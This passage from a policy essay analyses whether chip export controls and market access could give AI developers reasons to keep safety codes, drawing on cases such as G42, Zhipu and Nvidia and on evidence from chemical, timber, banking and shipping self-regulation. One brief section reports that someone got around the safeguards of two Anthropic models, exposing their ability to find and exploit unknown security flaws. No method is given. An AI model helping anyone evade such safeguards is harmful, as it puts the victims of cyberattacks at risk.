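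A joint list would give the partners something like Wassenaar's control list without Russia's veto. Pax Silica also includes Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which have never belonged to Wassenaar but import large numbers of chips. However, the declaration describes cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies", as quoted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), so each government keeps its own. Press reports mention five proposed working groups but no duty to consult before approving a sale that another partner has refused. The security group would be an obvious place to discuss such a no-undercut rule.

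For now, American export officials don't trust a country much more for being a member. The day after Singapore signed, the United States published a rule requiring licences for advanced chips sent there. Singapore may well be a sincere partner, but American officials weren't prepared to rely on its controls alone.

Equipment remains a point of disagreement. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that Washington must rally its partners to keep equipment critical to China's military ambitions out of China. The bill on allied equipment suppliers, which may be added to the annual defence bill, suggests that some in Congress aren't satisfied with the matching lists either.

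### Whether controls create rival suppliers

Critics argue that strict controls help the rivals they are meant to hold back. A Chinese data centre operator that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which can then use the money to improve its chips and software. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but the mechanism is real. China can also retaliate with its own controls. FPIF reports that China began to require licences for rare-earth exports in April 2025 and had approved barely a quarter of foreign applications by June.

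According to the National Academies study, American controls might do exporters relatively little harm if their products were more advanced or cheaper. Nvidia's chips have that advantage, but Nvidia still loses customers that aren't allowed to buy them.

There is less evidence that Huawei can make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That many chips as powerful as Huawei's 910C, which has a TPP of roughly 12,500, would together match about 46,000 of Nvidia's B300s. Some private estimates were several times higher than Kessler's, partly because Huawei had stockpiled components from TSMC. His figure is also well over a year old, and Huawei has probably expanded production since, so it is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese companies can make in 2026.

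The main limit is equipment. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest circuits in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. They also have trouble getting the fast memory that AI chips need. Chip controls raise demand for Huawei's products, while equipment controls restrict how many it can supply. The critics' argument would be much stronger if the United States restricted chips but its allies kept selling the machines to make them.

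Good Chinese models are weak evidence that Chinese chips have caught up, because Chinese developers also trained on Nvidia chips. If the latest rules cut off that supply, Huawei's output will matter more.

Kessler expected most or all of Huawei's 2025 chips to stay in China. If output grows enough for Huawei to export in quantity, the suppliers will face a seller outside their agreements, because China belongs to neither Wassenaar nor Pax Silica. A Malaysian data centre that couldn't get a licence for Nvidia's chips could then buy Huawei's, even if every member had kept its promises.

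## Companies subject to both safety codes and export controls

A government that controls the supply of chips could restrict them to developers that keep strict safety promises. A developer that chose a light code would then lose computing power as well as reputation. The United States has no such system, but it has made export decisions about several companies that had signed safety codes. In the cases of G42, Zhipu, Nvidia and Anthropic, officials don't appear to have treated a signature as a reason to grant or refuse access.

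### G42's chips and its Chinese ties

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, depends on American chips. In 2023, American officials and members of Congress worried that its links to Chinese companies could help China get the chips. G42 then cut many of those links, and it also made safety promises.

| Date | Chinese ties and chips | Safety promises |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Chief executive says G42 is phasing out Chinese hardware | |
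| February 2024 | Its investment fund has sold its Chinese holdings | |
| April 2024 | Microsoft invests $1.5 billion, with security assurances to both governments | |
| May 2024 | | Signs the Seoul commitments |
| February 2025 | | Publishes a safety framework |
| November 2025 | US approves sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | |
| July 2026 | Chips without a licence until 6 April 2027 | |

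G42's safety promises went further than most because they included outside *compliance reviews*, in which an independent party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) names only G42 and Anthropic as having committed to such reviews.

Since all these promises came before the November 2025 approval, the dates don't show whether they helped, but the government's stated reasons are more informative. In November 2025 the Commerce Department said the approval depended on strict security and reporting requirements. BIS explained its July 2026 decision in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export* (2026), citing the UAE's defence partnership with the United States, its part in the war against Iran, its investments of over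 $1 trillion in America and its own controls on sensitive technology. BIS didn't mention G42's safety framework or any safety code.

Press accounts also point to political reasons. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati forces had carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and that Emirati officials lobbied the White House directly. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser who controls G42, had also helped arrange a $500 million investment in a cryptocurrency company the Trump family had started. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

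The other companies that benefited are perhaps the best evidence that safety codes didn't matter. BIS allowed eight American companies to receive chips in the UAE without a licence. They include Google and OpenAI, which have signed most of the codes, but also Oracle, which signed neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments. BIS also intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company that signed neither. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Emirati developer that signed the Seoul commitments, isn't named, although it may qualify as part of the government.

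G42's framework may still have reassured Microsoft or some officials, but G42's access doesn't depend on the outside reviews it promised. To keep its approval after 6 April 2027, G42 must either become an American company by then or apply again, and BIS would judge the application by American security and foreign policy interests. G42 plans to become a company owned mostly by American investors, according to Hindustan Times.

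### Zhipu and the Entity List

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments on the same day as G42. In January 2025, BIS added Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries to the *Entity List*. Suppliers need a licence to deal with organisations on this list. BIS said the companies had advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

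The stated grounds for Zhipu's export-control listing don't include its safety commitments. Its failure to publish a safety framework can't have been the reason either, because the Seoul deadline for publishing one was still a month away. The listing doesn't explain the missing framework very well, since seven other signatories, including IBM and Samsung, hadn't published one by late 2025.

The controls on companies headquartered in China had already cut Zhipu off from the best American chips. BIS reaffirmed those controls in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig. The listing extended the licence requirement to everything covered by American export rules, including far less advanced chips.

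Zhipu's listing also kept it from benefiting when Washington relaxed its policy on chip sales to China in January 2026. The new conditions, published in the Federal Register, exclude sales prohibited by other rules on who may use the chips. Zhipu can't simply rent the chips from a Chinese cloud company either, because buyers must screen their own customers. A Chinese developer that isn't on the list can apply for the chips even if it hasn't signed any safety code.

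### Nvidia's signatures and its sales

Nvidia signed the White House commitments on 12 September 2023. Five weeks later, BIS announced controls on the A800 and H800, two chips Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the 2022 limits. Nvidia signed the White House Accord in September 2026, and seven weeks later BIS restricted remote access to the company's chips.

Nvidia's safety promises concern the models it develops, while the export controls concern what other people do with its chips. Even if Nvidia tested its own models thoroughly, BIS wouldn't know who was using an H100 in Shenzhen.

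Nvidia's sales to China have depended on a fee and on limits to chip performance. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there if the US government received a 25% fee. The policy that BIS adopted in January covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, but the newer B300 is far too powerful.

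The seller must also show that its Chinese orders won't take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar chips for American customers. An independent party must test the chips before they leave the United States, which is a stricter check than any in the voluntary codes. But the test only confirms that the chip is no more powerful than the seller claims, and doesn't assess the safety of the models the buyer will train.

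### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

If a good record on safety codes protected a company from export controls, Anthropic should have been among the best protected. It had signed the White House and Seoul commitments and the whole EU code, and SaferAI had graded its safety framework highest.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, which tells one company that it needs a licence without setting a general rule. As *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes, Anthropic then needed a licence before any foreign person, even one working legally in the United States, could use its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

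The reported reason was that someone had found a way around the safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find unknown security flaws and write working code to exploit them. On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos, the more specialised model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first letter, with tighter safeguards.

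Of the four histories, this one comes closest to linking safety with access. If the reports are right, the government restricted a model because its safeguards had failed, and Anthropic regained its foreign market after strengthening them. But the government acted because of what the models could do, and signing the safety codes didn't protect Anthropic from the order or determine the terms for lifting it. The department published no criteria that another developer could use to avoid the same restrictions.

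Business and government customers in allied countries also suffered, losing the models without warning and usually with no remedy under their contracts. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Legal commentators saw the order as the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. The November 2026 rule removed a separate control on the weights of the most advanced models, according to Holland & Knight. But the letter relied on the broader 2018 export law, not that control, so the department could probably send another letter.

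### The Validated End-User programme

For about two years, the United States had a programme that offered chips in return for verified standards. Under the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves a foreign customer in advance, and suppliers can then ship to it without applying for a licence each time. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres that October. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be secure.

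In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the data-centre programme in two. Companies from the United States and certain allies could get one approval for data centres around the world. Companies based elsewhere, except in countries under arms embargoes, could get approval for data centres in particular places, up to a set amount of computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

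Under the rule, a certified company in a country such as the UAE or India could get more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for the whole country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). The ordinary limit was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, so one certified company could have obtained roughly 320,000.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* set out much more specific conditions than most safety codes did.

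| Subject | What a certified operator had to do |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Meet a demanding US government standard, with an accredited outside assessor confirming it every year |
| Buildings | Have no windows in the core server areas, and keep guards on patrol or sensors with a 15-minute response |
| Model weights | Store the most advanced weights on dedicated devices, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them |
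| Chinese and other restricted ties | Have no ties to military or intelligence users, and stop depending on advanced chips from restricted countries |
| Chips | Report the number and type at each site twice a year |
| Human rights | Prevent use of the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance and similar abuses |
| Dangerous abilities in models | No testing required |

An operator that broke the conditions could lose its certification and its supply of chips. An outside assessor would have examined the data centre's security every year, which would have helped to protect model weights, the area where companies scored worst under the White House commitments.

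But the conditions covered safety only where it overlapped with American security. A certified operator could have rented its chips to a developer that had never tested whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. BIS could in principle have added such a test to the conditions, because it already had a way to collect evidence and penalize failure.

Nobody knows how many companies would have changed their practices to get the chips, because the data-centre programme was never properly tested. After the Trump administration decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, companies in many countries no longer had a limit to avoid. Baker McKenzie pointed out that the rule remained formally in place into 2026. BIS abolished both the rule and the programme that November.

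### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a version of this exchange with safety standards at its centre. It would certify countries, so a company couldn't get chips merely by signing the right code. The system would work as follows:

1. A new International AI Organization would set minimum safety standards and check whether each country had adopted them and could enforce them.
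2. Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified ones.
3. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries.
4. In the strictest version, a country would have to apply both restrictions to keep its own certificate.

One suggested standard would have governments license developers, large training runs and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Its example of a large training run is one that uses 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would reach 10^24 operations in about a month.

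At present, a government that attracts developers with light regulation gains their business. Under certification, light regulation could cause all of that country's developers to lose their chip supply and many of their foreign customers, which would give them a reason to lobby for stricter enforcement at home. A no-undercut rule among the certified countries would make it harder for buyers to find a more willing supplier.

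Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits governments. If a country's oversight fails to meet those standards, the US aviation authority can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States. The proposal also cites research finding that treaties linked to trade are much more likely to achieve their aims.

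But certifying countries is unfair to some companies. A careful developer would lose its chips if its government was too lax to be certified, and could recover them only by moving or persuading it to change, while a careless developer in a certified country would keep its chips until the regulator there caught it. Trager and colleagues would let the new organisation inspect companies for governments that lack the staff. This would help small countries whose main problem is money, but not countries whose governments don't want strict rules.

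The strictest version also has a weakness. If one major market left, others might stop enforcing the restrictions too, and the system could unravel.

### How much chip access could achieve

The case for tying chip access to safety compliance is strongest where checks are rare. In the earlier model, a company cheated on the strong code because complying meant losing 6, while cheating meant a one-in-five chance of losing 10, an average loss of only 2.

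Suppose that only companies in the strong code can buy chips, and that a company caught cheating loses them. If the chips are worth 20 to a company, it expects to lose 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 6 by cheating, the same as by complying. If they are worth more than 20, it complies, even with no improvement in the checks. The earlier version assumed that chips were worth only 3 and that companies that cheated kept them. For a developer that trains large models, losing access to chips would probably hurt far more than losing a badge.

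A weak code then stops being attractive, because it can't offer chips. Better auditing of the strong code doesn't have this effect by itself.

The link still depends on somebody finding that one breach in five, and outside compliance reviews are an obvious way to do that. Homewood and colleagues expect these reviews to improve compliance, partly because people tend to do better work when they know an audit is coming. Employees may also tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers.

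However, if developers had to pass a compliance review to get chips, they could make sure they passed by promising very little in their frameworks. The supplier government would also need an *adequacy review*, which examines whether the framework itself is good enough. That requires a common minimum standard, which Trager and colleagues' proposal would provide and the Seoul commitments don't.

Higher stakes might also make the reviews less honest. Employees would have more reason to hide a skipped test if admitting it could lose the company its next data centre. Developers would also be reluctant to let a foreign government's inspectors near their most valuable secrets. Trager and colleagues deal with this by leaving inspections of the leading developers to the developers' own governments, although those governments may not want to fail a national champion.

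### When the supplier has other aims

The main objection is that the countries that control the chips often care more about other things than about safety. Washington rewarded the UAE for its help in a war and listed Zhipu for its alleged help to China's military. A safety review seems unlikely to have changed either decision. If a close ally failed one, an American president would be tempted to overlook it, and a Chinese developer that passed would probably still face restrictions because it is Chinese.

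Trager and colleagues partly accept this. They expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, since governments already restrict chip exports for other reasons. That is reasonable for suppliers, but it weakens the incentive to get certified for anyone who might lose access to chips even if certified.

If the supplier might cut off the company for reasons unrelated to safety, the company risks less by cheating, so the chips have to be worth more before it will comply. The table shows how much more they have to be worth in the model, keeping the chance of detecting cheating at one in five.

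| Chance of losing the chips regardless of safety | Value of chips needed to make complying worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 20 |
| 50% | More than 40 |
| 75% | More than 80 |
| 100% | No amount is enough |

Zhipu, in the last row, is on the Entity List and already isn't allowed to buy the chips. An offer to sell chips to careful developers therefore gives it no reason to be careful unless the US government would also take it off the list.

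G42's position is better but not secure. Over about two years, its options for getting chips included individual licences, the VEU programme, a national limit that nobody enforced and a place on a list that expires in April 2027. If it had spent heavily to meet the VEU conditions, it would have prepared for a programme that no longer exists. Some of that work might still help with an application to BIS, but a company that expects the terms to keep changing will probably spend more on lobbying and less on meeting any one standard.

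Unreliable access also encourages countries to build alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe did so despite decades of alliance with Washington. If buyers of chips and models do the same, the supplier will eventually have less leverage over them, on safety or anything else.

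### What excluded companies still have to gain

Developers that lose access to American chips still have reasons to be careful. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers in China must register their public AI services and pass security assessments before release. In July 2025 a Chinese association also updated the voluntary industry commitments of December 2024, adding a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Five companies that hadn't signed the first version signed the new one.

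Exclusion may change which promises a company makes more than whether it makes any. A Chinese developer has good reasons to satisfy its own regulators and industry association, but fewer to answer questions from abroad. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results, so foreign customers and governments can't use them to judge whether the models are safe.

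Access to foreign markets could do more than access to chips to change that. Zhipu can't buy H200 chips, but it can still sell its models in many countries. The import half of Trager and colleagues' proposal would therefore give Chinese developers and their government something to gain even if the United States never relaxed its chip controls. The EU's AI Act already uses market access in a similar way.

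A more modest experiment with chips is possible without a new treaty. If G42 hasn't become an American company by 6 April 2027, it will have to apply to stay on the approved list, and the commerce secretary will have 30 days to decide. The department could ask for the results of the outside compliance review that G42 has already promised. This would cost the government very little and give at least one developer a commercial reason to keep a safety promise. But if G42 becomes an American company in time, it won't need to apply.

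## Industries where the choice of code or supervisor has been measured

No AI safety code has been in force long enough, or has had enough companies both inside and outside it, for anyone to measure how much safer it makes them. Older industries offer better data. American chemical companies have had a voluntary code since the late 1980s, and timber companies have chosen between rival codes since the 1990s. Many American banks have two supervisors that take turns overseeing them, and shipowners choose which country's rules apply to their ships. These industries differ from AI in important ways, but in chemicals, timber and banking, researchers could compare companies, and sometimes the same company, under stricter and looser arrangements.

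### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Companies set their own targets and graded their progress themselves. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that ignored the code, but it never did.

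King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with the rest of the industry. They used the toxic emissions that factories reported to a federal register, with data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

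Members polluted more than similar companies when the code began. They were also larger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members' slower improvement doesn't mean that their emissions went up.

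When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. Their study is fairly good evidence that the code didn't speed members up, but weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

Dirty companies may have been more eager to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate this selection from the effect of the code. If a company joins because its plant in New Jersey is under local pressure to clean up, its plant in Louisiana also comes under the code, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. They used differences of this kind across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its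 pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equals about four years of cuts.

The method makes the debatable assumption that companies don't carry cleaner technology from one of their plants to another. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft of the paper, found increases of only 7–9% in air pollution per plant employee, and only in some versions of the calculation. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the draft nor the later paper found that members on average polluted less than comparable companies.

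The code seems to have done much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate shrank to 0.66 accidents. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, according to their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

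The difference is probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while emissions mostly harm other people. A company therefore has reason to use its competitors' advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. The benefit may not have lasted, though. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant effect of membership on accidents between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because the rest of the industry had caught up.

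In this case, companies chose between one code and no code, so it provides little evidence of how they would choose between two. It does show which companies may want public credit for joining a code when nobody checks whether they follow it.

### What outside certification added

Responsible Care's members had trouble showing outsiders that they kept their promises. Li and colleagues report that a campaign group telephoned 192 plants in 1992 with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other members. When the campaign group repeated its survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information.

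From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member. This should be a good test of whether outside checks can make a weak code effective. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

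The auditors' task probably explains much of this. They certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but didn't hold its emissions to any particular limit. The White House Accord has a similar weakness, because its auditors will assess whether a developer's controls work as the developer intended.

Laws and regulations also came to cover more of the code's original activities, rising from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002, according to an early draft of the emissions paper (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). That left less for auditors to add. Members could also get one certificate for both Responsible Care and ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. This spared them a second audit, much as a shared secretariat could spare AI developers a second report, but neither standard sets a limit on pollution.

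### Forests: rival codes in the same market

After governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio summit in 1992, environmental groups turned to labels on wood (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007, *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*). The best-known label is the Forest Stewardship Council's (FSC). The American timber industry then founded its own, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). The two labels now cover about a third of the timberland that American companies harvest.

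According to *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards* (2018), pessimistic scholars expected businesses to drift towards the most lenient code, while optimists expected competition between codes to make them stricter.

Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, compared the two American codes on 48 issues from 2008 to 2016. Both covered much the same subjects throughout, and both added mandatory requirements. But the FSC added more of them, so the gap between the codes widened. The FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's may even have benefited them. Some of the differences were large:

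| Subject | FSC | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing forest for other uses | Forbidden, except in limited areas with lasting conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent, on public and private land | A written policy that recognises their rights |
| Threatened species | Survey for them, or assume they are present | Protect them at known sites |
| Public reporting and consultation | On public and private land | On public land |

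The lenient code therefore didn't weaken the strict one, which counts against the pessimists. Nobody can tell whether competition strengthened either code, because there is no similar country with only one code for comparison. Without a rival, the FSC might have tightened its rules faster, and the SFI might not have tightened its rules at all.

The comparison also covers only the written rules. *Comparing certification standards in the U.S* found that the American codes had similar effects in practice on chemical use and the protection of vegetation beside streams. An AI developer's choice of code could also matter less than the wording suggests, if auditors interpret different codes the same way.

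#### What the codes did to forests in Chile

Evidence from Chile covers more than the wording of the codes. Around 2000, Chilean companies were replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. Three voluntary schemes banned this in similar words and called for outside monitoring: the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), an industry-backed code called CERTFOR, and an agreement that companies negotiated with environmental groups.

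*Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) used land-use data from 1986 to 2011 to compare properties under each scheme with similar properties under none. FSC certification alone reduced the rate of conversion by about 0.87 percentage points a year, and the negotiated agreement alone reduced it by about 0.51. These effects are large, since conversion across all the properties averaged between 2% and 2.5% a year. CERTFOR alone had no significant effect.

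Companies that joined several schemes generally did no better than those in one. In some versions of the analysis, properties with FSC certification alone did better than those also covered by the negotiated agreement. This suggests that signing many codes may not be a sign of safety.

Since landowners chose their own schemes, the FSC may have attracted those who could comply most easily. Its properties had lower rates of forest clearing beforehand. Heilmayr and Lambin allowed for past clearing and other measurable differences, but not for how much an owner cared. They suggest that the FSC did better because companies and environmental groups wrote its rules together, though they accept that they can't prove this from the data.

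Buyers played a large part. In 2002 campaigners ran advertisements in the *New York Times* urging Americans to buy only FSC-certified Chilean timber, and the retailer Home Depot helped bring the companies and campaigners together. Pressure from foreign markets later led the industry that had founded CERTFOR, a lighter code, to adopt the stricter FSC standard as well.

#### Paying for a lenient auditor

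A company can also sign the strict code and then look for a lenient auditor. The FSC lets landowners choose among competing certifiers, who visit the forest every year and report violations that the owner must correct. Isman (2024), in *Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification*, collected more than 6,000 yearly records from the Americas and large parts of Asia for 2015 to 2019. Other things being equal, the most lenient certifier reported about a third as many violations as the strictest.

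Landowners seem to value this leniency. Isman estimates that they would pay over $4,000 more for a certifier one standard deviation more lenient, which is a typical gap between certifiers. That is about 40% of the average fee. Changing certifiers is expensive, which stops many owners from shopping around.

Checks on the certifiers helped. An inspection by the FSC's accreditation body, which licenses the certifiers, was associated with roughly twice as many reported violations. Isman also simulated the accreditation body suspending the most lenient certifier. Almost 6% of participants would leave the FSC, but overall compliance would rise by 2.5%, even counting the forests that left. If the FSC made all its certifiers much stricter, departures would eventually outweigh the gains.

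These figures come from a model, and Isman measures compliance by the violations that certifiers report, since nobody observes the unreported ones. But the trade-off is the same as in the earlier model of a company choosing between codes, where better auditing drove the company away. Moderately stricter auditing would apparently drive away few enough forest owners to be worthwhile.

### Banks: two supervisors, one set of rules

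The best evidence that supervisors differ comes from American banks. A state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. At many of these banks the two alternate, with one examination every 12 or 18 months. They apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest). The law sets the rotation, so the bank can't choose which supervisor examines it next.

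*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank. The sample covered state banks with assets under $10 billion between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital against losses when federal examiners were in charge.

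This design removes the selection problem in the chemical and forest studies because it observes the same bank under both supervisors. The effects of leniency are harder to establish. Agarwal and colleagues reported in the 2012 version of their paper that states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, but those states may have had weaker economies or riskier banks for other reasons.

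Agarwal and colleagues also changed their explanation for the differences. The 2012 version suggested that the industry's influence over its supervisors explained some of them. By 2013, they had found no support for the idea that state examiners went easy on banks because they hoped to work for them. They put more weight on state supervisors' smaller resources and concern for the local economy. An honest supervisor can therefore be lenient, which matters for governments that want their national AI champions to succeed.

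The rotation shows that supervisors differ in how lenient they are, but it doesn't show that banks seek out the lenient ones. Banks can change supervisors by changing their charters, and supervisors might compete for these banks by being lenient.

Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, is the best-known example of a company switching supervisors. In March 2007 it moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being accommodating. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and Bank of America bought it in 2008. This one case can't show that the new supervisor caused the trouble, because Countrywide had made many of its bad loans before the switch.

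In 2010 Congress abolished that office and made it harder for troubled banks to switch supervisors. A bank under a formal enforcement order generally can't change its charter unless its current supervisor has had a chance to object. This works like the no-undercut rules among supplier countries. None of the voluntary AI codes has an equivalent, so a developer criticised by one code's auditors could immediately sign another code.

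### Ships: a lenient flag and a strict port

Shipowners have the freest choice. A ship follows the safety rules of the country where it is registered, known as its flag state, and an owner in Greece or Japan can register a ship in Panama or Liberia. Flag states earn fees from registration, so they have a reason to offer light supervision to attract owners.

But a cargo ship has to enter ports. In 1982 a group of European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, agreeing to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors apply international safety conventions even to ships whose flag states never ratified them, and can detain a ship until its owner fixes the defects. The authorities share their results, so an owner can't escape a bad inspection in Rotterdam by sailing to Marseille.

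The shared records also put ships with lenient flags at a disadvantage. The group publishes white, grey and black lists of flags based on how often inspectors detain their ships, and it inspects high-risk ships more often. Under rules introduced in 2011, a ship with a blacklisted flag could be banned from the region's ports after its third detention in three years. A registry that wants business from reputable owners therefore has a reason to be stricter.

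It is harder to tell how much safer this makes ships. A ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection will tend to look better at the next even if the inspection changed nothing, and fewer recorded defects don't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

Port inspections work only on ships that need to use the ports that inspect them. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, owners of old tankers carrying Russian oil have moved many of them to little-known registries, such as Gabon's. These ships trade mainly with countries willing to receive them, so a ban from European ports has little effect on them.

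### How far the results carry over to AI

AI has far fewer companies to watch than Responsible Care, which had 130 members in the 1990 data, enough for a poor performer to hide among. Only about ten developers received the EU AI Office's questions about safety, and officials and journalists can follow each one. The closest match may be the American nuclear industry, which King and Lenox discuss as a counterexample to their findings. Its association had few members and the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it appears to have reduced the risk of accidents considerably. The EU's code has similar legal backing. But unlike AI developers, power companies weren't racing one another to build the next reactor.

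A small market also gives each company more power over its auditor. A forest certifier can afford to lose one client, but an auditor that specialises in the companies behind the White House Accord has only six possible clients. The incentive to be lenient that Isman measured could well be stronger in AI. Letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor would help reduce it.

There are too few AI developers for researchers to compare hundreds of members and non-members, as they did for chemicals, but they could copy the bank study. If two evaluators took turns testing the same developer's models against the same standard, differences between their reports would show which one was more lenient. Models change between tests much faster than banks do, so both evaluators should ideally test some of the same models.

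Harm from AI is also harder to see. Factories report their emissions to a public register, and satellites can detect forest loss. Even with such data, Responsible Care's members improved no faster than other companies. AI has no comparable measure of risk, and the worst outcomes the codes aim to prevent are rare or haven't happened yet. California's incident reports will help, but a developer with no reported incidents may be careful or lucky, or may have failed to notice them.

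The contrast between pollution and accidents probably applies to AI too. Developers have good commercial reasons to prevent failures that annoy paying customers, with or without a code. They have less reason to prevent harm to strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that someone planned with their model. Light codes are therefore most likely to fail on risks to strangers, where they matter most.

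In a survey that the FSC commissioned, about half of consumers in 33 countries recognised its timber label, according to Isman, but very few people who use a chatbot could say which codes its developer has signed. Home Depot's role in Chile suggests that pressure from a few large buyers can be enough, even if most consumers don't know the codes. Governments and big companies that buy AI services could require a strict code in their contracts. They would also have to refuse the lighter one as a substitute, which is harder when the best model comes from a developer that has signed only the lighter code.

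Chip suppliers have some of the leverage over AI developers that ports have over ships, because a developer can choose its safety codes but can't train a leading model without many advanced chips, which few companies make. However, a port inspector examines the ship itself, while a chip supplier learns who the customer is and how much computing power it wants, but not whether the model is safe. Ships also return to port repeatedly, whereas a developer that owns its chips needs the supplier only when it wants more. A developer that rents chips can lose access at any time.

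Chinese chips could give developers an alternative, as ports that accept the old tankers do for shipowners. The more computing power Huawei can supply, the less a developer loses by failing an American check.

A large market is a closer parallel to the port. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can test the model itself, as a port inspector examines the ship. A developer can stay away, as some tankers do, but it then loses its European customers. Port inspection is effective because inspectors routinely detain ships that fail and other authorities can see a long record of inspections, but the AI Office doesn't yet have a comparable record or practice of enforcement.
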